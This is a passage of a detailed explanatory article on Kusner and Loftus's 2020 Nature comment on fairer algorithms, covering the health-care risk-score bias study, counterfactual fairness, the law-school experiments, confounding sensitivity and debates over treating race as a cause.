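# Kusner and Loftus's 2020 Nature comment "The long road to fairer algorithms"

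## What the comment argues, and its health-care example

*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* is a 2020 opinion article in Nature by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus about discrimination by algorithms. Banks, police forces, courts and hospitals use algorithms to predict how people will fare, and then decide whom to lend to, watch, release or treat. The algorithms learn from past records, so if those records reflect unequal treatment, the predictions can repeat it. Researchers call the study of this problem algorithmic fairness, and a characteristic on which nobody should face discrimination, such as race or sex, a protected attribute. Kusner and Loftus argue that correcting such discrimination requires a model of its causes.

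In 2020 Kusner worked at University College London and Loftus was an assistant professor at New York University. (Kusner has since moved to Polytechnique Montréal and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.) They had been developing causal methods for fairness with their colleagues Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva since 2017. In *Research*, a list of publications, Loftus calls the comment a "high level overview" of that work. Nature's editors commission comments, which offer expert opinion. In a 2009 guide for contributors, *Other submitted material*, the editors describe the section, then called Commentary, as agenda-setting and often provocative, and ask for writing that researchers and policy makers in any field can follow. This account relies on the comment's published opening and on Kusner and Loftus's other work.

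### The opening argument

Kusner and Loftus begin with an algorithm, used by hospitals across the United States, that underestimated the health needs of Black patients. It used health-care cost as a proxy for health need, which is hard to measure directly. Black patients were no healthier, but their costs had historically been lower because systemic racism impeded their access to treatment.

Kusner and Loftus generalize from this case, writing that most algorithms "exploit crude correlations in data". Many of those correlations are by-products of more important social relationships. For example, spending is lower, by definition, on patients who cannot get treatment. Other correlations are accidents of one dataset and will not appear in the next. Kusner and Loftus therefore argue that finding and reducing discriminatory relationships requires a model of the causal pathways that produced them.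 Their strongest claim is that "only by unearthing the true causes of discrimination" can anyone build algorithms that correct for them.

How much of this holds up depends a good deal on the health-care case, and researchers know that case in unusual detail.

### The health-care study

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial risk score typical of its industry. Health systems and insurers use such tools to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and closer coordination. By industry estimates, the tools are applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th,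 it sent their details to a primary care doctor, who considered whether to enroll them.

Outside researchers rarely get access to a proprietary algorithm's data, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the quantity the algorithm was trained to predict, and the patients' later medical records. The sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured and in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, the researchers compared the score, which the algorithm computed from the previous year's insurance claims, with how ill the patient turned out to be and how much their care cost. If a score means the same thing for everyone, Black and White patients with the same score should be about equally ill.

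Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. However, Black and White patients with the same score had similar health-care costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

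The bias came from the label, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict, which here was total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm did not use race as an input. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even an accurate forecast of spending would understate their need.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on doctors' records of illness that would not be available when making a forecast, and never brought in sicker White patients from below the line. So 46.5% is not the share that ranking all patients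 by illness would produce.

A more practical estimate comes from three new algorithms that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on the hospital's data, identical except for the label.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
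| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group but made the forecast of spending somewhat worse. Doctors' own judgment had a much smaller effect. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The team then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the method the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

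Loftus (2020) classifies the case as "sampling bias" in a February lecture, *Statistical aspects of algorithmic fairness*. That seems a loose fit, because sampling bias concerns who gets into a dataset. These patients were in the dataset, and the problem was how the algorithm's makers measured their need.

### A causal model of need, access and cost

A causal model is a set of variables, with arrows and equations stating which variables influence which, and how. For the health-care case a small one will do:

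need → cost ← access ← race

Illness and access to treatment both raise cost, and race affects access through the way society treats Black patients. This simplified graph has no arrow from race to need, though a fuller one might well include it.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a causal model as a set of observed variables *V*, unobserved background variables *U*, and functions *F*, one for each observed variable. Each function computes its variable from its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing into it, and some of the background variables. To intervene on a variable, the modeler replaces its function with a chosen value and follows the effects along the arrows.

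The following example is this reference's own, with made-up numbers. Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Treating one condition fully costs $2,500 a year. Ann gets 90% of the care she needs and Beth, who lives far from a clinic and cannot easily leave work, gets 60%. The equation for cost is

cost = $2,500 × need × access

which gives $9,000 for Ann and $6,000 for Beth. An algorithm that forecasts cost perfectly will rank Ann well above Beth, although they are equally ill. Beth would need six conditions to match Ann's score.

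If we intervene on access by raising Beth's to 90% and leave her illness unchanged, her cost rises to $9,000, so the whole gap came from access. If we intervene on cost, for example by raising the prices on Beth's bill until it totals $9,000, neither her health nor her access changes, because no arrow leads from cost to either.

Intervening on access is different from looking up patients who already have good access. Those patients may differ from Beth in other ways that also affect cost. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, show the difference with three variables, where *Z* influences both *A* and *Y*, and *A* also influences *Y*:

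A = aZ + noise, and Y = bA + cZ + noise

If someone sets *A* to 1, the expected value of *Y* is *b*, but if someone only observes that *A* is 1, it also depends on *a* and *c*, because a high *A* is a sign of a high *Z* (assuming *a* is positive). A randomized trial isolates *b* by cutting the link between *Z* and *A*, which is still present in ordinary hospital records.

### Does correction require the true causes?

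"Crude correlations" does not describe the health-care algorithm very well, because its cost forecasts were good and the bias showed up again in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. That arguably helps Kusner and Loftus, since more data and a better fit would not have fixed the problem. The health-care case contains no example of a chance correlation, which fresh data will usually expose without a causal model.

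The claim that correlations are often by-products of social relationships has firmer support, but Obermeyer and colleagues do not settle which relationships are responsible. Poverty may keep insured patients from care through problems with transport, work or child care. Race may also act more directly, through discrimination, distrust or the way doctors and patients deal with each other. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more preventive care. The trial is an intervention in the strict sense, and it is evidence for one of several possible pathways.

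Loftus and colleagues use graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 to explain why finding discrimination takes a causal model. The university admitted 44.3% of men who applied and 34.6% of women. Within each department the rates were about the same, but more women had applied to the most selective departments. Whether that is fair depends on why they did so, which the admissions figures alone do not show. The statisticians who first analyzed the data pointed to socialization and education, which is a causal claim, though they did not draw a causal graph.

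The word "only" is harder to defend, because the manufacturer's fix removed 84% of the measured bias without anyone having to work out why Black patients' costs were low. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that new statistical techniques are "not required" and that developers must change the labels. In the example of Ann and Beth, ranking by need produces a tie and takes much less knowledge than correcting their costs. Dividing each cost by access also produces a tie, at $10,000, but requires a measurement of access and the right equation. If an analyst puts Beth's access at 75%, her corrected cost is $8,000 and she falls behind Ann again.

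Other repairs don't need a full model either. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel used the synthetic patient data released by Obermeyer's team. They kept future cost as the label but removed past spending and demographic details from the inputs. The smaller model identified more of the high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every program size they tried. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) used a data-driven metric to choose the least biased of the same three labels, using the records of just 1,024 patients.

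Still, each of these repairs depends on some causal knowledge. Somebody had to suspect that cost reflects access as well as illness before looking for a better target. Loftus and colleagues make a more modest claim than the comment does, and it fits the health-care case. They concede that a model with no stated causal assumptions can make the same predictions as one that states them, but argue that its designers are usually reasoning about causes anyway and would do better to say so.

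The switch also depended on the hospital having records of illness. Criminal justice often has no comparable records, since nobody records all offenses and algorithms are trained on arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same arrest record, one of them from a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably offended less, because fewer offenses there lead to the same record, yet is more likely to be arrested again. If neighborhood has little effect on offending itself, adding it to the inputs improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of crime. Whether to leave it out depends on assumptions about how arrests come about, which cannot be tested with the arrest data.

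Even the improved health label raises a similar worry. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, list documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease and warn that a label may record undertesting. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills. The graph therefore needs another arrow, from access to recorded illness. We can't tell from the 84% figure how much this matters, because that figure is based on the count of recorded conditions. A better label also only changes who gets into the program, and Beth's clinic is still as far away. Someone who wants to shorten that distance does need to know why her access is poor, so the phrase "true causes" is apt here. But those causes are very hard to establish. As Jessica (2023) puts it in the title of a blog post, every use of causal inference in machine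 learning has a "ridiculously hard social science problem" underneath it.

### Writing for general scientists

In the lecture, Loftus recommends the comment as reading "for a fairly general audience", and the opening suits one. It describes Black patients who get too little care before it introduces any theory. It uses no formulas and illustrates its one technical idea, a proxy, with an example. The word "causal" appears only after the reader has seen a case where the cause plainly matters.

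Kusner and colleagues wrote the 2017 paper for specialists in machine learning and, unlike the comment, put the theory before the examples. After a short introduction, they fix their notation, define four existing criteria of fairness, and set out the formal causal model. They then state their own criterion, counterfactual fairness, under which the prediction for a person would be the same if their protected attribute had been different. The examples, on car insurance and policing, come after that.

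The comment's opening is also less cautious than the 2017 paper and the lecture, since it includes no similar caveat about the model. In the 2017 paper, the authors call the choice of equations "a strong assumption". In the lecture, Loftus puts an asterisk beside "correct model of the world" and calls it a "big assumption", though a transparent one.

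## How a causal model can define and test fairness

In the 2017 paper that began the technical work behind the comment, Kusner and colleagues propose a causal definition of fairness as an alternative to several statistical ones. They argue that some of these statistical definitions can increase discrimination, depending on how the protected attribute relates to the rest of the data.

In all the definitions, *A* is the protected attribute, *X* is whatever else the records contain about a person, and *Y* is the outcome to predict, such as whether a borrower repays a loan (1 for yes, 0 for no). *Ŷ* is the algorithm's prediction of *Y*. *P* means probability, and a vertical bar means "given that".

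### Four definitions that leave causes out

Fairness through unawareness means leaving the protected attribute out of an algorithm's inputs:

Ŷ = f(X)

Loftus observes in the February 2020 lecture that people tend to see this kind of equal treatment as fair. But other inputs can carry the same information. An address often predicts race quite accurately, and the health-care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs without using race.

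Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar people. For two people *i* and *j*,

Ŷ(i) ≈ Ŷ(j) whenever d(i, j) is small

where *d* measures how different they are for the task at hand. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed this in 2012, suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might choose *d*. Loftus and colleagues reply that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair distance. So many variables differ by race or gender that it is hard to find a distance that keeps discrimination out.

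Demographic parity is the condition that predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1)

One definition of fairness requires a bank to approve the same share of male and female applicants. Loftus calls this definition a personal favorite for its "elegant simplicity". However, meeting it can force the bank to treat two very similar applicants differently because one is a man and the other a woman, which the law sometimes prohibits.

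Equality of opportunity makes the same demand, but only among people who really do have the good outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Under equality of opportunity, a bank approves the same share of the borrowers who would repay in each group. Its weakness is that it assumes the recorded outcome is unbiased. For example, an algorithm trained on arrests can satisfy this definition and still reproduce any bias in who gets arrested.

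Some of these criteria also conflict. In a well-known dispute, the news organization ProPublica accused the company Northpointe of racial discrimination because its COMPAS score, which estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, violated equalised odds. This stricter relative of equality of opportunity requires equal prediction rates across groups for every true outcome. Northpointe answered that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given prediction was equally reliable for each group. Both sides could be right, because other researchers then proved that no score can have both properties except in special cases, such as perfect prediction. Kusner and colleagues see little reason to insist that predictions match *Y* in either sense if *A* influences *Y* through discrimination.

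### The counterfactual definition

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same individual if some fact had been different. Loftus gives a personal example in 2021 slides titled *Causality and the normative dimensions of machine learning*. Loftus got into graduate school, but with a different gender might have applied to another department and been rejected. The example raises the question of whether that would have been fair.

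Counterfactual fairness applies the same kind of question to a prediction. In the notation that Loftus and colleagues use, a predictor satisfies it if

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every person, every prediction *y* and every other possible value *a′* of the attribute. *U* is the person's unobserved background variables, such as talent or temperament. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction the person would get if *A* were *a′* and everything that *A* influences had changed to match. Both sides of the equation are conditional on the same facts, *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*, because both are about the same person. The equation uses probabilities because the records rarely reveal *U* exactly.

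Kusner and colleagues compute the right-hand side with a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. Given the person's actual *X* and *A*, work out which values of *U* are likely.
2. Change the attribute. Intervene on *A* to set it to *a′*.
3. Recompute its effects. Keep *U* as inferred, run the other equations forward, and see what the algorithm now predicts.

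Comparing averages would take weaker assumptions, for instance by asking whether the mean prediction would change if everyone belonged to one group or the other. As Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, an average effect of this kind covers the whole population and uses no prior observations, while a counterfactual starts from particular observed facts. An average can therefore hide effects on individuals. Loftus and colleagues imagine an algorithm that predicts 1 for half the population only if they belong to group 1, and for the other half only if they belong to group 0. Half the population would get a 1 whether everyone were in group 1 or in group 0, so the average effect is zero even though each person's prediction depends on their group.

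### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. As a graph:

race (A) → red car (X) ← aggressiveness (U) → accidents (Y)

To put numbers on this, let *X* be a score for how strongly a driver's choice of car leans toward red, and let

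X = A + U, and Y = 2U

A driver with *A* = 1 and *U* = 3 has *X* = 4 and a true accident rate of 6. The insurer sees only *A* and *X*, from which it infers that *U* = 4 − 1 = 3. It then sets *A* to 0 and recomputes *X* as 0 + 3 = 3. The accident rate is still 6, because race does not affect it.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and fits a straight line that predicts accidents from *X* alone. If the variance of *U* is four times that of *A*, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2 × 4/(4 + 1) = 1.6. The algorithm fails the test because the predicted accident rate falls by 1.6 when *X* falls from 4 to 3, even though the driver and their temperament are the same. It also charges the group with *A* = 1 more on average, although in this example that group drives no worse than anyone else.

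If the insurer includes race, linear regression gives the formula 2X − 2A, or 2(X − A). For our driver, the result is 2(4 − 1) = 6 with the actual race and 2(3 − 0) = 6 with the other race. The results match because the formula uses race to subtract the part of X that comes from race.

The fair formula can also give different predictions to people whose cars look the same to the insurer. A driver with *A* = 0 and *X* = 4 must have *U* = 4, so the prediction is 8. That driver really is more aggressive, and an algorithm without access to race could not detect the difference.

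Loftus retells the example in the lecture with gender in place of race, under the heading "Chief Justice Roberts is mathematically wrong". In 2007, John Roberts wrote that the way to stop racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. The heading somewhat overstates the point, since Roberts was making a legal and moral claim, which arithmetic cannot refute. But the example proves that ignoring a protected attribute can create unfairness in an otherwise fair world.

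Adding the attribute does not always make predictions fair, though. In a second scenario, a city predicts arrests from residents' race and neighborhood, and living in a more heavily policed neighborhood itself raises the chance of arrest. Suppose *Y* = 2*U* + *X*. Regression on *X* and *A* now gives the prediction 3*X* − 2*A*, which is 10 for our person with the actual race and 9 with the other. To be counterfactually fair, the city would have to predict from *U* alone. The data on *A* and *X* could be identical in both scenarios, and only the causal graph explains why adding the attribute works for the insurer but fails for the city.

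### Which predictors are fair?

A variable is a descendant of *A* if a chain of arrows leads from *A* to it. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor that uses only non-descendants of *A* is counterfactually fair.

The proof follows the three steps. Let *W* be a non-descendant of *A*. Step 1 uses only the person's actual data, so it gives the same distribution for *U* whichever value of *A* we plan to try. Step 2 changes only the equation for *A*. In step 3, a variable can change only if *A* appears in its equation or in an equation upstream of it, which is not the case for *W*. So *W* has the same distribution under *a* and *a′*, and so does any prediction computed only from non-descendants of *A*. In the red-car graph, *U* is a non-descendant of *A*, while *X* is a descendant. The formula 2(X − A) follows the rule even though it contains *X*, because it equals 2U.

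The lemma does not require a predictor to be accurate. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that an algorithm that flips a coin is counterfactually fair. Silva describes the definition as a filter on information, and modelers can still build the most accurate predictor possible from the information that passes.

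The lemma permits some surprising inputs, such as a mother's race, which influences her child's race and is not a descendant of it in the causal model. Kusner and colleagues reply that if this seems wrong, the list of protected attributes is mistaken and should probably include the mother's race. Silva adds that the definition never required protecting the mother's race, because deciding what to protect is a value judgment.

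The strict definition can also exclude too much. At Berkeley, department choice was a descendant of gender, so the definition rules it out even for someone who considers that choice free and fair. For such cases, Kusner and colleagues sketch a variant in which the modeler marks some causal paths as acceptable and removes only the influence along the others.

### Three levels of assumptions

To use the lemma, a modeler needs some non-descendants. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to get them, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

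At Level 1, the modeler uses only recorded variables that *A* does not influence. This requires only a rough causal ordering. But race and sex influence so much of life that few or no such variables may exist.

At Level 2, the modeler proposes hidden variables that influence the recorded ones with some randomness, and justifies them with knowledge of the subject. A computer estimates the hidden variables for each person. The algorithm in the 2017 paper draws many plausible values of *U* for each person, trains a predictor of *Y* on them, and averages the results to make a prediction for a new person.

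At Level 3, the equations are fully deterministic. Modelers commonly treat each recorded variable as a predictable part plus an error term, such as X = f(A) + error. They can then calculate the error exactly and use it as an input. This approach extracts the most information but requires the strongest assumptions.

Nobody can check all of those assumptions, because nobody observes the same person with both values of *A*. Suppose the records contain only *A* and *X*, and *U* is symmetric around zero. The equation *X* = *A* + *U* then produces the same data as a rival model in which *X* = *U* for group 0 and *X* = 1 − *U* for group 1. Even a randomized experiment on *A* could not tell them apart. But for a person with *A* = 1 and *X* = 4, *X* in the other group would have been 3 under the original equation and −3 under the rival.

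Kusner and colleagues accept this and call such equations "in general unfalsifiable". Yet in the abstract of a keynote talk, *Fair algorithms, causality, and measurement*, Loftus lists falsifiability among the reasons for making strong assumptions, along with interpretability and transparency. Both statements can be true of different parts of a model. For instance, if a Level 3 model has error terms that are independent of race, predictions from those errors should have the same distribution in every racial group, and data can contradict that. Other assumptions may become testable if someone later measures a hidden variable. In the 2021 slides, Loftus suggests that every causal graph may be "importantly wrong" but argues that a graph at least lets critics say which part they disagree with.

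### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, college grades (GPA) and law-school entrance exam score (LSAT). They trained the predictors on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

Level 1 could not be used here because they believed that race and sex influence GPA, LSAT and first-year grades. For Level 2 they proposed a hidden variable called knowledge, which raises all three and is independent of race and sex. For Level 3 they predicted each student's GPA and LSAT from race and sex, and used the errors in the fair predictor instead of the original values. For a student with a GPA of 3.4 and a predicted GPA of 3.1, the error would be 0.3.

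The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of a prediction's mistake.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Errors in GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were larger than the full model's, by 6.4% for Fair K and 5.2% for Fair Add. The paper describes this as trading off some accuracy. I would not read too much into the small gap, since Silva points out that these data have a low signal-to-noise ratio, so nobody predicts the grades very well. The comparison also measures accuracy against first-year grades, which the paper itself assumes are biased. By 2020 Loftus was listing the supposed "trade-off" between accuracy and fairness among the bad ideas to attack.

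Kusner and colleagues then tested whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair, assuming that their own Level 2 model was true. They fitted the Level 2 model to the real data and used it to simulate students, once with their actual race and sex and once with a different race or sex, and compared the predicted grades. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware model's did too, though less. Changing sex made almost no difference, because the fitted Level 2 model had only a very weak link from sex to GPA and LSAT.

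This check doesn't test whether the causal model is right. Fair K passes automatically because, in that model, changing someone's race doesn't change their knowledge. If unequal schooling affects what students know, knowledge becomes a descendant of race and the guarantee no longer holds. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues answer this objection by saying that researchers normally test causal methods on simulated data that fit the assumptions, to learn how the methods behave with limited samples. They leave robustness to later work. That seems a fair defense of the algorithm, but a law school deciding whether to use Fair K would also need evidence that the causal model is right.

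Researchers still use the law-school data as a benchmark. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, reran the comparison on 20,798 students. With linear regression, the errors were 0.85 for the full model, 0.86 for the unaware one and 0.90 for the counterfactual one, the same order as in the original comparison. With random forests, a more flexible method, the errors were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.75, so the counterfactual model was more accurate than the unaware one. How much accuracy the counterfactual model loses therefore depends partly on the type of predictor. Kim and Kim also report that the distance between different groups' predictions fell from 1.03 to 0.47 to 0.13 across the three models, though this distance is closer to a measure of demographic parity than of fairness to an individual.

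Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, recover some of the lost accuracy. Among students with the same estimated ability, their method finds where each student's predicted grade ranks within their own racial group, then replaces it with the average across groups of the predictions at that rank. Its error was 5.4% higher than an ordinary model's, compared with 8.6% for Fair K, and it removed more than 99% of the ordinary model's measured unfairness. Its guarantee still depends on a valid causal model, and other researchers draw this one differently. The graph in *FairPFN* (2025) adds arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades, for the plausible reason that each comes before the next.

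In the February 2020 lecture, Loftus recommends the counterfactual approach as a way to probe the limits of other definitions of fairness. Loftus does not advocate that everyone use the counterfactual definition, and allows that there may be no single right answer. The red-car example is good for probing those limits because it works even if no real insurer's data match it. The law-school predictors require much stronger assumptions, since a school that relied on them would have to believe that the causal graph is correct.

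## What happens when the causal model is wrong or disputed

A law school that uses the fair predictors from the 2017 experiment has to trust a causal graph. Often several graphs fit the same records, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether discrimination took place.

### Same data, different causes

Take a made-up country where a quarter of the people belong to a religious minority. An exam board records each candidate's religion and result. In the majority, 60% of candidates pass, and in the minority 40% do. One explanation is that examiners mark minority candidates down:

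religion → result

Another is that examiners treat everyone alike, but that birthplace, which nobody recorded, influences both religion and schooling:

religion ← birthplace → result

Suppose 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority come from the countryside, where schools are poor. One third of rural candidates pass, compared with two thirds of urban candidates. The minority's pass rate is then 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 40%, and the majority's is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 60%, as before.

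Birthplace here is an unmeasured confounder, a common cause of two or more variables that is not in the data. If a college admits everyone who passes, its rule is not counterfactually fair under the first graph, because some minority candidates who failed would have passed as members of the majority. Under the second graph the rule is fair, because a different religion would not have changed their results. The remedies also differ, since one country needs better examiners and the other needs better rural schools.

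Statisticians call a causal quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Here the effect of religion could be 20 percentage points or zero, and a larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the same two pass rates. Recording birthplace would show which value is right. Other causal quantities can't be identified even with a perfect experiment, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

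### How much damage could confounding do?

If a modeler cannot tell from the data how strong the hidden confounding is, they can still ask how much harm a given amount would do. Statisticians have used this kind of sensitivity analysis since the early debates about smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, including Kusner and Silva, apply it to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019).

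They return to the law-school data with a guessed model in which race influences college grades and entrance exam scores, and grades influence exam scores. The guessed model treats the unexplained parts of grades and scores, the errors, as independent. A rival model has the same arrows, but its errors have a correlation *p*, as they might if family money paid for tutoring that raised both. The test has four steps:

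1. Fit the guessed model and train a fair predictor on its errors.
2. Choose a value of *p* and fit the rival model to the same data.
3. Treat the rival model as the truth, and use it to work out each student's grades and scores had their race been different.
4. Give the predictor both versions of each student, and average the squared difference between its two predictions.

The result, which the paper calls counterfactual unfairness, is zero if the guessed model is right. Experts can then look at the value of *p* at which unfairness becomes unacceptable and judge whether that much confounding is plausible. With more than two features, a computer searches for the most harmful set of correlations below a chosen limit.

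In the law-school data, unfairness rose noticeably as *p* moved away from zero, gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and faster again above that. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the last. Negative correlations increased unfairness less. A second experiment used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organization, and produced a similar curve. In both datasets, the fair predictor was less unfair at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one that used race as an input and one that didn't.

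That comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the ordinary predictors are scored by their squared distance from the fair predictor's output, not by how much their predictions change when race changes. The correlations are also only between grades and exam scores, not between race and either one, so the experiments do not cover confounding like that of religion and birthplace.

If nothing confounds race and every equation is linear, correlated errors do no harm. Let *A* be the group, *G* the grade and *L* the exam score, with *G* = −*A* + error. The equations *L* = *G* + error and *L* = 0.5*G* − 0.5*A* + error can produce the same data if the errors in the second model have the right correlation. Under both models, moving someone from group 1 to group 0 raises *G* and *L* by 1 each, so the fair predictor's output stays the same. Confounding could matter in the experiments because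 they allowed curved relationships.

### Fairness under several models at once

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva (2017) try to make predictions that are roughly fair under every causal model on a list. They imagine a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job leaves less time to study. Experts might disagree about whether race affects study in other ways, or whether a job also directly lowers the chance of graduating on time. Someone with strictly meritocratic views might want hours of study to count as the student's own achievement whatever caused them, and data could not resolve that dispute because it is about values.

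The method allows a prediction to change by up to a tolerance ε when a person's protected attribute changes. If a model contains randomness, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A computer then trains the predictor to minimize

prediction error + λ × (unfairness under model 1 + unfairness under model 2 + …)

where unfairness is the amount by which the change exceeds ε, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The modeler picks the smallest λ that meets the tolerance.

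An example with made-up numbers shows why they allow a tolerance. Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers an applicant's test score by 4 points in one model and by 10 in another. A member of group 0 who scored 80 would have scored 76 in group 1 under the first model and 70 under the second. A predictor that is exactly fair under both models must give the same prediction for all three scores. It must therefore give the same prediction for any two members of group 1 whose scores are 6 points apart. If a higher score may never lower the prediction, everyone in group 1 must get the same one.

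A tolerance of ε = 0.3 grade points lets a straight-line predictor make some use of the test, rising by at most 2 × 0.3/6 = 0.1 grade points per test point. The more the models disagree, the less the predictor can use the test. If they differ by 20 points instead of 6, the limit falls to 0.03.

Russell and colleagues tested the method with the two law-school models from the original 2017 experiment and with two graphs for predicting reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. They required the tolerance to hold for 95% of people under both models. In the law-school test, accuracy fell toward that of a constant predictor as ε shrank. In the reoffending test, predictors with strict δ settings clearly beat a constant predictor and came closer to ordinary accuracy as ε grew. With δ = 0.5, a linear predictor matched a neural network once ε reached 0.13, but the guarantee may fail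 half the time at that setting.

These tests were lenient, because the rival models came from the same team and shared most of their causal arrows. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS objected that the method needs a finite list of candidate models and asked where the list would come from. Russell and colleagues argued that averaging over the candidates would not help much, since a prediction that is fair on average could be badly unfair under each model.

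### Is race something that one can change?

Other critics doubt that any list of causal models could contain the right one, because they think race is not the kind of thing that can be a variable in a causal model. In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu begins with an experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under randomly chosen names. Names common among White Americans, such as Greg, got 50% more callbacks than names common among Black Americans, such as Jamal. The usual reading is that the experiment isolates the effect of race.

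Hu, who builds on work by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, replies that race consists of social practices, institutions and expectations. If unequal schooling is part of being Black in America, a Black and a White applicant with the same schooling do not differ only in race. Hu also asks why nobody runs the experiment with the names Katie and Claire. A gap between Greg and Jamal looks like discrimination because of the history behind those names, and Katie and Claire have no comparable history.

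Counterfactual fairness avoids part of this problem because it lets schooling and grades change along with race, but the modeler then has to specify how they change. Jessica quotes a later passage by Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His White counterpart, Greg, could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 at the same school, or a 3.82 at another school, depending on which racial gaps the modeler corrects for.

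Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a similar objection to the law-school example. They conclude that social categories most often "may not admit counterfactual manipulation". They describe the example slightly inaccurately, writing that everything except race stays the same for the student, whereas the 2017 method keeps only the background factors fixed. But their question about what exactly the modeler is changing still needs an answer.

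In 2017, Kusner and colleagues called it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treated an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. On this view, a résumé experiment intervenes on one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it. They added that without plausible causal chains from race to outcomes, nobody could claim that the unfairness is real.

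*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) makes the shorthand precise by using models at two levels. It gives the analogy of a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Redness causes the pecking even though nobody can change red to blue without changing the shade. Similarly, race is at the higher level, and its constituents, such as names, education and social norms, are at the lower one. Race causes worse treatment if changing race by changing its constituents changes the treatment.

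This seems a good answer to the charge that the idea is incoherent. But it doesn't determine which Greg is the right one, because a modeler still has to choose which lower-level features make up race. Mossé and colleagues accept that different choices lead to different verdicts about discrimination, but argue that their framework at least makes those choices explicit.

### Who gets into the data

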